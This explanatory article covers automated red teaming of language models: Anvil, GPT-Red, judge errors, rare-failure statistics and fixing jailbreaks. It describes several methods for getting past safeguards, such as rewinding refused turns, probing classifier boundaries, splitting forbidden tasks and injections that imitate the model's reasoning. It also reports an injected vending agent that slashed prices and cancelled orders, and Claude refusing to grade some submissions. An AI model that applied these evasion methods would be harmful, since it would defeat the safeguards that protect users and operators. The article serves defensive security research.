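An attacking program can also go back a step. If the target refuses at the tenth message, the attacker deletes that message and tries a different one, so the refusal doesn't stay in the conversation. In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Fable 5, the attacker had up to 400 turns and could rewind this way. According to SC Media, the attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time on Fable 5 and 56.6% on Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple and did not represent real cyber operations.

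### When the judge is wrong

A person who runs a few dozen attacks can read every answer, but a program that runs 100,000 needs an automatic judge, whose mistakes affect the results. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 attacks succeed, and the judge recognises all 20 but also wrongly counts one in every 1,000 failed attacks as a success. It will report about 120 successes, of which only a sixth are real. Monitors have the same base-rate problem when attacks are rare.

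The usual remedy is to check apparent successes again. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* sent each one to five judge models and counted it only if at least four agreed. Its first version used three judges and a simple majority. As with two classifiers in series, a panel helps less if its members make the same mistakes.

Judges also miss real successes. In the February 2025 challenge, Anthropic asked Claude to compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards and decide whether enough of the details matched. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, because it was trained to avoid dangerous material and some of the answers were dangerous. Other answers were disguised, and Claude needed an extra step to decode them. Anthropic found that correcting these problems would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions, since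 most participants had run the grader again.

The later bounties graded each question with a marking scheme that models generated from an unguarded model's answers. This makes the grading more consistent, but the developer still sets the passing threshold. An answer with half the expected details passes even if it omits the step that makes a weapon work, while an answer with only that step fails.

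An adaptive attacker makes the judge's task even harder, because it keeps whatever changes raise its score. If the judge rewards length and technical vocabulary, the attacker will increasingly favour long, technical answers, whether or not they are correct. A judge that is accurate on ordinary transcripts may therefore be less accurate on the transcripts that an adaptive search produces.

Attacks on agents are often easier to judge. If the goal is to change a price or send a file, a few lines of ordinary code can check whether that happened, without assessing how harmful a piece of text is. This is one reason automated search suits prompt injection so well.

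### Varied attacks

A loop that stops at the first success tends to find the easiest weakness, and if it restarts in the same way, it will probably find the same one again. This produces the repetitive collection that Zorz warned about. It also makes the loop a poor test of a repair, because blocking that one attack cuts the success rate to almost zero while leaving every other weakness in place.

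Searchers can add variety by starting each session with a different strategy, or by rewarding an attack only if it differs from earlier ones. They can also search for categories of question instead of single prompts. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for categories that lead a model to break the written rules for its behaviour. Programs that optimise a single prompt often produce text that no real user would type. A category is general enough to turn up in actual use but specific enough for a tester to reproduce the failure. The method mainly targets failures that ordinary users would run into, so it complements a search for jailbreaks.

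### Training an attacker or prompting one

The attacker in the loop can be a general model with instructions and tools, or a model trained to attack. The first is quicker to set up, and it improves whenever a stronger general model comes out. Training costs far more, but it changes the model's parameters to make moves that worked in the past more likely, so the attacker doesn't have to rediscover them in each session.

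A general model's safeguards can also prevent it from attacking. Anvil is built on Claude, and Anthropic tested it with Claude's safeguards left on. According to Zhidongxi, the safeguards blocked 97% of the red teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An outsider trying to copy Anvil with the public version of Claude would run into those safeguards, although an open-weight model would not present the same obstacle.

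Training the attacker and the defender against each other is an older idea. When the Claude 3 models were current, Anthropic described a version in which one model generates attacks, the developer trains another to resist them, and the two steps repeat. OpenAI has since done this on a much larger scale.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained mainly to find prompt injections. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded when an attempt works and becomes more likely to repeat it. It also used self-play, with GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models training against each other at the same time. OpenAI used as much computation for training GPT-Red as for some of its largest post-training runs, which turn a raw language model into a product.

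GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a valid failure, such as a successful injection. A defender earned a reward when it resisted the attack and completed the user's original task. The second condition is essential because an email agent that ignored every email would be immune to injections in email but useless. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards, so GPT-Red had to find new ones. The variety among the defenders probably helped too, since a trick that worked on only one of them would not have earned much.

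Each training environment had a threat model that specified what GPT-Red could control and what would count as success. Depending on the environment, it might control part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. These limits keep the search realistic. If an attacker could rewrite the user's own instructions, it would succeed easily, and the developer would learn nothing about injection.

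By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. An early version found a class of attack that OpenAI considered new, in which the attacker imitates the model's own reasoning. This attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and has used its attacks to train later models.

To compare GPT-Red with human red teamers, OpenAI rebuilt a set of injection scenarios from an earlier public competition. Both separately attacked GPT-5.1 in these scenarios, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red teamers in 13%.

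This is a large gap, but the number of attempts matters a great deal, and OpenAI does not give it for either side. If every attempt had the same chance of success, whoever made it, people who broke 13% of the scenarios would have broken 84% with about 13 times as many attempts. Real scenarios vary in difficulty, so people would probably have needed more. A program can easily make 13 times as many attempts as a person, which is a real advantage for an operator but a different one from having better ideas.

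OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in businesses of this kind, built Vendy. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could send attacks and see which tools the agent used in response. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

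The vending machine test shows that attacks developed in a simulation can carry over to a live system. Many real attackers would not have such a close simulation, but some could build a rough copy, or practise on the real machine if nobody was watching for failed attempts.

OpenAI also tried to separate the effect of training from the strength of the underlying model. It set GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5, with instructions to attack, against a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens. The sample is small and comes from the attacker's own developer, but the result is what one would expect if the training had taught skills that carry over to new targets.

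### Anvil

Anvil, which Anthropic presented in November 2026, relies on Claude's general abilities and adds a structure for attacking. It starts many independent Claude sessions that attack the target model and its classifiers in parallel. Researchers can supply opening strategies, such as spreading a request over several messages or making it in another language. Each session then adapts to the replies it gets.

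Much of active search consists of finding the classifier's boundary, the line between what it lets through and what it blocks. A tester rewords or translates a blocked request and tries again until a version passes. In the cyber tests, more than 84% of sessions included at least five such attempts in a row. Testers also divided a forbidden task into smaller ones that looked harmless, and searched for the boundary again at each step.

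Anthropic's previous best system could rewind a conversation, but it had no tools for probing the classifier's scores or exploring complicated strategies. It completed 75 of 124 cyber tasks, while Anvil completed 118 on a similar budget. Both systems attacked the same targets, so the rise in success rate from 60% to 95% came from better search. A low success rate in an automated test can therefore reflect a weak attacker as easily as a strong defence, and this caveat applies to the 5.4% reported for Fable 5 in June.

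The search can also measure how much work a safeguard adds for an attacker. Anvil needed between 100 and 1,000 messages to get most of the cyber tasks done without safeguards. Safeguards raised that to between 1,000 and 10,000 but didn't stop the attack, and the largest increase was 28-fold. On the hardest set of tasks, which involved exploiting old flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Anvil sent the guarded model about 2,800 messages per task.

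Anvil's best-known result concerns biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says that in February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks as well as all its bounty participants combined. It expected the method to involve substantial automation. One reason it gave was that it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than a bounty can imitate. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic declared the goal met on 6 October 2026.

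The comparison matched eight questions from the bounties with three generations of classifiers, for 24 pairings. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) explains that each pairing compared Anvil with the best human submission from bounties held between 20 April and 11 September. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak in 23 pairings and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties stayed open for weeks or months.

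Anvil also found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic compared three of them with the two best candidates from human testers in the latest bounty, and Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case. So the classifiers that had held out well against human testers in 2026 were weaker than the bounty results alone suggested.

### Machines compared with people

There is strong evidence that machines search faster. Besides the biological tests, Anthropic ran Anvil against safeguards that keep Claude from revealing its hidden reasoning. Human experts sent about 102,200 requests before they found their first substantial leak, while Anvil sent 435. Zhidongxi put the ratio, 235 to 1, in its headline, but it is very uncertain because it is based on only one first discovery from each side. If each side had a constant chance of success per request, the true ratio could plausibly be between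 about 12 and 4,500. Even a ratio of 12 would be a large advantage. The worst leaks each side found were about equally severe, so Anvil's gain here was in efficiency and in the number of tasks it could cover.

The comparison on cyber tasks depends on what counts as a success. Outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported breaking 11. Anthropic examined the records and rejected nine of these because the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic's rule required the guarded model to carry out every step itself. Anvil met this standard on all 24 combinations, each within three and a half hours.

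The rule makes sense for a test of one model's safeguards, but a criminal would ignore it and use a second model for whatever the first refused. The experts scored 2 out of 22 on Anthropic's task, but 11 out of 22 may be closer to what they could have achieved as attackers. Anvil's score is higher by either count.

Another difference is that Anvil had tools for probing the classifier's scores, so it could tell whether a rewording had brought a request closer to getting through. An outside attacker normally sees only whether a message passes. It is reasonable for an operator to use all the access it has, and a search with better access should find more. But some of Anvil's lead over people may come from these scores, and an attacker with an equally good program but no scores might do worse.

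Both sets of comparisons come from the companies that built the attackers. Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had met the goal it announced in advance. Radar Digital notes that the company presented no independent validation, and that the results cover one set of questions and safeguards. The 24 pairings are not fully independent tests, because they reuse eight questions on three related classifiers. The size of the lead is therefore uncertain and may differ for other safeguards, though these limits don't make it likely that people were really ahead.

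Machines did less well on variety. Anthropic took samples of attacks on the biological classifiers from people and from Anvil, and had Claude sort them into 54 clusters by strategy. People had found 48 of the 54 strategies (89%), and Anvil had found 36 (67%), including 6 that people missed. An operator that had replaced its bounty with Anvil would have missed 18 strategies, a third of those known.

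Anvil made better use of its strategies than people did. It scored higher on average in 21 of the 30 shared clusters. Among the strategies that only one side found, the median score was 0.65 for Anvil's and 0.38 for people's. Many of the 18 human strategies were therefore fairly weak as people had carried them out. A program that is good at refining attacks might make them stronger, and an operator could test this by giving them to Anvil as opening strategies.

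The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many strategies both sides missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing a first catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Anvil found 30 of the 48 strategies that people found, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all existing strategies, its 36 would imply a total of about 58, including about four that neither side found.

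The estimate is almost certainly too low, because it assumes that the two searches were independent. Claude learned from human-written text, including text about jailbreaks, and researchers could give Anvil opening strategies that people already knew. Both searches would therefore tend to find and miss the same things, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The number of clusters also depends on how finely Claude divided them, and a strategy missing from Anvil's sample may have appeared elsewhere in its records.

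The humans in these comparisons were bounty participants and outside teams working under a developer's rules. The comparisons did not include, for instance, the government specialists who had found weaknesses in earlier classifiers, or a person who directs a program and steps in when it gets stuck. Pairing a person with a program in this way may be the strongest approach, since experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage classifiers after the bounty had found none.

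## What do search results say about safety in real use?

Many tests of a well-defended system find few failures, and some find none. How much an operator can conclude from a test that finds no failures depends on how the tester chose the inputs.

### No failures in 100,000 trials

In the simplest case, a tester draws *n* conversations at random from the same mix as real use, and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is *p* per conversation, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can reject any rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible is the solution of

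(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If *n* random trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

With 100,000 trials, the limit is 3 failures in 100,000. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could pass this test and still fail 3,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would require 300 million clean trials, as many as the service's entire traffic over three days.

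The true failure rate may be far below the limit, but a test with no failures doesn't show how far. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when the probability of failure is much smaller than 1/*n*, the tester almost always sees zero failures, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. A single failure raises the limit only from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two equally safe systems can easily differ by one failure through luck.

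The rule assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If an automatic judge catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6,000 a day. It also assumes that the trials are independent. A tester who runs 10,000 prompts ten times each has 100,000 trials, but has not tested the other prompts that users might send.

### Attackers do not choose at random

Suppose one phrasing makes the system fail 90% of the time, but only one ordinary conversation in a billion contains it. A random test of 100,000 conversations has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. Ordinary users will run into the failure about once every 11 days, so the clean test result describes their experience fairly. An attacker who knows the phrasing can send it 10,000 times in a day and cause 9,000 failures, three times the supposed limit.

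A tester can apply the rule to attacks instead of ordinary conversations. If an attacking program makes 100,000 independent attempts and all of them fail, its success rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. Someone who runs the same program a million times could still expect up to 30 successes. The limit doesn't apply to a different program, because the rule covers only the distribution that the tester sampled.

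Even without a jailbreak, an attacker can repeat a request or reword it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of both on five small open-weight models. They used 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak added. When they took only each model's single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

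The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but more with over 1,000.

Judge errors may account for part of these increases. If a judge wrongly called one harmless answer in 10,000 harmful, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests after 10,000 samples per request. Olmo's much lower result suggests the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

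Rewording had an even larger effect. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to get past any safeguards. Microsoft's Phi-4 had roughly a one in a million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes in its original wording. For one paraphrase, the chance was 19%, about 200,000 times as high. A tester who tried only the original wording would have concluded that the model almost never answers this question.

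### Forecasting from near misses

A test without failures can still contain near misses. Jones and colleagues use them to forecast failures on a larger scale. They estimate each test query's chance of producing the harmful behaviour (its elicitation probability), even if it never did so during the test, and then extrapolate from the riskiest queries. In one of their examples, a developer has 100 jailbreaks that all failed and wants to know whether any of 100,000 similar ones would work.

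The method converts each elicitation probability *u* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln u), which rises with *u*. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, implies that the far end of such a distribution usually takes one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of S(ψ) is close to a straight line:

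ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Among *n* queries, the riskiest should have roughly the score that one query in *n* exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/*n* and solving gives

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Since *a* is negative, the score rises as *n* grows. The forecast for the highest elicitation probability is then exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. If this trend continues, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would have a probability of about 0.2%, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%. The developer would have good reason to expect harmful answers after release, even though the test might not have produced any.

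To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the true values. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been very far off.

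A developer should worry most about forecasts that are too low, since they could lead it to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. This measure misses part of the risk because a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a revealing keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

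Sampling whole answers is expensive when harmful ones are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by applying importance sampling to the model's outputs. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model would have been to write it:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [P(answer) / Q(answer)] × h(answer).

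Here *k* is the number of answers, *P* and *Q* are the probabilities under the original and unsafe models, and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With 500 samples, the team could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. A tester who took 500 samples from the original model would see no harmful answer about 95% of the time. The method needs access to the model's parameters, which a developer has but most outsiders don't.

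*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling is impractical, by splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one answer in ten reaches a certain level of harmfulness, one in ten of those reaches the next level, and so on for six levels, the final level has a probability of one in a million. Each step only requires the tester to estimate a probability of one in ten. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that the forecasts of Jones and colleagues are more accurate for its rare failures.

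All of these forecasts depend on future queries resembling the test queries. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt, and they checked their forecasts only on query sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test set. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go a thousand times beyond the range they checked. Angell and colleagues reported accurate predictions for unseen queries, but they split their paraphrases at random, so nearly every original request would have had paraphrases in both parts of the split. This makes the "unseen" queries unusually easy to predict.

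The method may be more useful for monitoring than for a single test before release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real traffic and forecasting how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. The forecast would then be based on the queries users actually send, and the operator could update it as those queries changed. A new jailbreak could still suddenly make the latest forecast obsolete.

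### Undiscovered bugs as unseen species

Software testers face the same problem with fuzzers, programs that feed other programs huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make them crash. A fuzzer may run for a week without finding a bug. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecological survey. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species, and statisticians have spent decades working out what the catch implies about the species that were missed. In this analogy, each input is an insect, and its species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as a path through the program or a bug.

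The simplest estimate uses only the species that appear once. Suppose a searcher has caught *n* insects, and *f₁* species are represented by a single insect each. Any one of the *n* insects could equally well have been the last. It would have been a new species at that point only if it was the sole member of its species, which is true of *f₁* of them. The chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is therefore about

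U = f₁/n.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls this figure the discovery probability, and the formula is the Good-Turing estimate. If a red team has 500 successful jailbreaks that use 40 strategies, and 12 of the strategies appear only once, the next success has about a 2.4% chance of using a new one. If all 40 strategies had appeared many times, the team could conclude that it would find few new ones with its current method.

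Böhme also uses *U* when a fuzzer has found no vulnerability. An input that exposed a vulnerability would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input exposes one is at most *U*. If the inputs are random, the rule of three gives a tighter limit whenever more than three species have appeared exactly once. The species approach is more helpful for deciding whether to continue, because it can also predict how many more discoveries a longer search would make.

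A modern fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the program, so it doesn't sample at random. Böhme tested the estimates on AFL, a fuzzer of this kind, with six programs and a total of 8.2 months of computing. The bias was reasonably low and shrank as the fuzzer ran longer. This is encouraging for automated red teaming, which adapts in a similar way. Language models are harder, though, because somebody has to decide whether two jailbreaks use the same strategy, while a path through a program has an exact definition.

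The estimate also applies only to the searcher that produced the data. Even if Anvil had found almost every strategy it could find against Anthropic's biological classifiers, it would still have missed the 18 that only people found.

### The cost of the next discovery

As a search continues, new bugs take much more computing power to find. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs and found that the number of discoveries grew roughly with the logarithm of the computing power. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer could find the same bugs in half the time. But finding one more bug in the original time might require twice as many machines, and the next bug might require doubling them again.

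In a simple model, one bug appears on average once in 1,000 inputs, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000, and so on. A search of N inputs usually finds the bugs that appear more often than once in N inputs. Testing twice as many inputs in the same time therefore finds about one more bug, while the bugs that the smaller search would have found turn up twice as fast.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then finds five more in a month with 2.5 million. After Google fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month. If the same pattern held for language models, an operator that had searched hard and repaired what it found would have a real advantage over an attacker with a similar budget. It would not have this advantage for any weakness it had found but left open, because an attacker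 could find the same weakness with little effort.

Böhme and Falk's results for larger clusters are simulated. They compressed the time stamps from existing runs as if the machines had been faster, and assumed that running many machines together adds no overhead. They also held the fuzzer constant, whereas attackers on language models can switch to a better searcher. Anvil, for instance, completed far more cyber tasks than Anthropic's previous system on a similar budget. An operator that extrapolated from the older system's slow progress would have underestimated what an attacker could soon do.

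### Why replay tests flatter a defence

A replay test can make a defence look almost perfect. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, and had usually tested them on fixed lists of known attacks or with general attack programs that weren't adapted to how each defence worked.

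The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested each defence against an attacker that knew the defence, adapted to it and had plenty of computing power. It used four kinds of attack. One used the model's internal gradients to choose words, another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model repeatedly alter the most successful prompts. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the team chose the method it thought most likely to work, and it checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled an automatic judge.

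The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants together succeeded in 100%. That comparison is between one program and hundreds of people, and it predates GPT-Red and Anvil.

Fixed lists of attacks are unreliable tests for two main reasons. First, they contain attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers may have trained the defence on those attacks or similar ones. Second, attackers have no reason to use only the attacks on the list. In most machine learning, a system that does well on familiar cases is still useful when a few unfamiliar ones arrive, but an attacker looks for the unfamiliar cases and then sends only those.

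The 12 results cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for each. They stress that failing to break a defence, even in an adaptive test, does not prove that it is secure, and they recommend that evaluators try as hard as they can to break it.

### GPT-5.6 and the attacker that trained it

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it released in 2026, fails on only 0.05% of direct prompt injections from GPT-Red, which OpenAI had also used to generate attacks for the model's training. The test used scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, and GPT-Red could revise its attacks as the target responded, which made the test harder than a replay of earlier attacks. But GPT-Red had finished its own training before the model was trained to resist it, so GPT-Red was not trained against the improved defenses.

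The result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack in general, but much weaker evidence about attackers who use other styles. OpenAI's other figures suggest that the style of attack matters. Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning nearly always worked on GPT-5.1 and now succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the rate could still be up to 200 times the headline figure. OpenAI also reports accuracy above 97% on several tests of injections hidden in web pages and developer tools, so the failure rate on those tests could be almost 3%.

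The 0.05% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. If attacks always succeeded in one scenario in 2,000 and never in the rest, the average would be the same, but repeated attempts would help only an attacker who found that scenario. An operator would want to know which case is closer to the truth, because the second problem might be much easier to fix.

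OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not achieve these results by refusing legitimate requests more often. The natural next test would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger versions of GPT-Red and says that scaling up this training has so far kept revealing new attacks that break existing models.

### How much effort an attack takes

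Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored how much effort their attacks took. They argue that a defence that can be broken by a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors should not count as secure in the way that encryption does. Nearly every safeguard on a language model fails by that standard. Operators can learn more by measuring the hours, requests or money needed to break a safeguard, because real attackers have limited budgets and a monitor may notice them while they try.

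Anthropic's 2025 public challenge to break its classifiers produced one fully successful attack in over 3,700 hours, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then developed an automated attack that also succeeded, although the attacker could see only whether the system had blocked each input. AISI believes this was the first automated attack to succeed against these classifiers. The 3,700 hours measured mostly manual work, so an operator could not have used the figure to predict how well the classifiers would withstand an automated attack.

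Anyone reporting an effort figure therefore needs to name the attacker. If the attacker stays the same, the figure can show whether a defence is improving. Anthropic has used Anvil in this way to compare versions of the classifiers that stop Claude models from revealing their hidden reasoning. Zhidongxi reports that the company built a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. With the library, an evaluation took three hours instead of about a day and still ranked the versions in the same order.

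Anthropic counted how many requests Anvil had to send before half of the sessions produced a substantial leak. With the current classifiers, that number was at least three times as high as with an early version. It rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1.

The measure can show progress that a success rate would hide. If Anvil eventually succeeded in every session against both versions, its success rate would be 100% against each, even though one had taken three times as many requests to break. The halfway point also depends less on luck than the time to the first success, which a single lucky session can determine.

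The benefit of a threefold increase in the number of requests an attack needs depends on the attacker's patience. Suppose that half of all attackers succeed within 1,000 requests, that a better classifier raises that number to 3,000, and that each request has a constant chance of success. An attacker who gives up after 500 requests would see the chance of success fall from 29% to 11%. For one who sends up to 10,000, it would fall only from 99.9% to 90%. So even with a classifier that deters casual attackers, the operator would still have to notice and stop persistent ones.

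Anthropic's library also starts from strategies that Anvil already has. Anvil can adapt the wording and the later steps, so the test is more demanding than a replay, but it shows little about how much effort it takes to break in with a new strategy. The figures will also go out of date. Zhidongxi reports that Anvil generally succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model, so breaking the same classifier may take fewer requests next year.

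### Search results compared with live traffic

The most direct way to test whether search predicts real security is to compare its results with the outcomes of real attacks. Anthropic has made this comparison for leaks of hidden reasoning. As it updated its classifiers, it tested them with replayed attacks and Anvil's adaptive attacks, and measured how often extraction succeeded in real requests to its models.

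| Measure | Model | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks that the classifiers missed | Not specified | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction in live traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate of extraction in live traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

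All three kinds of measurement improved, as an operator would hope if its tests tracked real security, but by very different amounts. The replay miss rate fell by a factor of nearly 80, while the live success rate on Opus 5 fell by a factor of 2.3. Predicting the improvement on Opus 5 from the replay test would therefore have given a far too optimistic figure. The threefold rise in Anvil's effort was closer to the live result, although effort is measured in requests rather than success rates, and the adaptive test used Opus 5.5.

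The live success rate fell to zero on Fable 5.1, but Zhidongxi does not give the number of attempts. By the rule of three, a true rate of up to 3% would still be plausible after 100 attempts without a success, and that limit would drop to 0.03% after 10,000, provided that future attackers behaved like past ones.

Anthropic made other improvements to its safeguards during the same period, and says it cannot attribute the whole fall in live attacks to Anvil. The evidence that test results and live results are related is also fairly thin, because any two measures that improve over time will appear to be linked, even if neither affects the other. The attackers may have changed as well. If the most skilled moved to a less protected model, the success rate would fall even if the classifiers had not improved. Anthropic could test the link better by introducing a new classifier for a random half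 of its accounts and predicting the difference in advance.

The live figures depend on monitoring too, since Anthropic can count only the extraction attempts it recognises. A successful attacker whose requests looked like ordinary mathematics questions might not appear in the figures. The replay and adaptive tests don't have this problem, because the tester knows that every session is an attack.

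An operator can compare its test results with real attacks only where those attacks are common. Rival developers have a commercial reason to extract Claude's reasoning, and at least one has tried on a large scale. Far fewer people seriously try to obtain instructions for a biological weapon, so an operator may never have enough real attempts to make the comparison, even though a single success could be catastrophic.

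## What happens after a weakness is found?

Search and monitoring give lasting protection only if someone repairs the weaknesses they find. A classifier may block one attack, but the weakness remains for an attacker who words the request differently. Reports can also go unanswered. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, as he and Adam Gleave recount in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

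An operator that acts on a report has to reproduce the attack, judge how serious it is and choose a fix. It then has to check that the fix works and doesn't make the product worse for ordinary users, and decide who else needs to know about the weakness.

### Reproducing and rating an attack

Because a language model's output varies, a report of a real attack can look false. If an attack works 5% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no success. The engineer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

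The engineer also has to attack the same system the finder did, with the same model, tools and classifiers. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken its safeguards and posted screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs. The product hands sensitive requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which may have produced those outputs instead.

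Anthropic said that the remaining outputs contained only general information from public sources. It added that talking a model out of its refusals is a well-known trick and does not disable the separate classifiers. By this account, Pliny had got past one layer of the defence and obtained nothing dangerous. But Anthropic was judging an attack on its own product, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand red teaming. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, and says that the developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity.

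### Fixes compared by speed and breadth

The fastest fixes tend to be narrow, apart from withdrawing the whole model. The times in this table are rough and vary between operators.

| Fix | Typical time | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | Minutes to hours | One attacker, whatever the method | The weakness, and the attacker's next account |
| Remove a permission | Hours to days | One kind of damage, whatever the attack | A model that still obeys the attacker in other ways |
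| Update a classifier | Days to weeks | The known attack and similar ones | Unfamiliar variants, and often more false positives |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Much of a class of attack | Some successful attacks, and all older versions of the model |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Every attack on it | No service for ordinary users |

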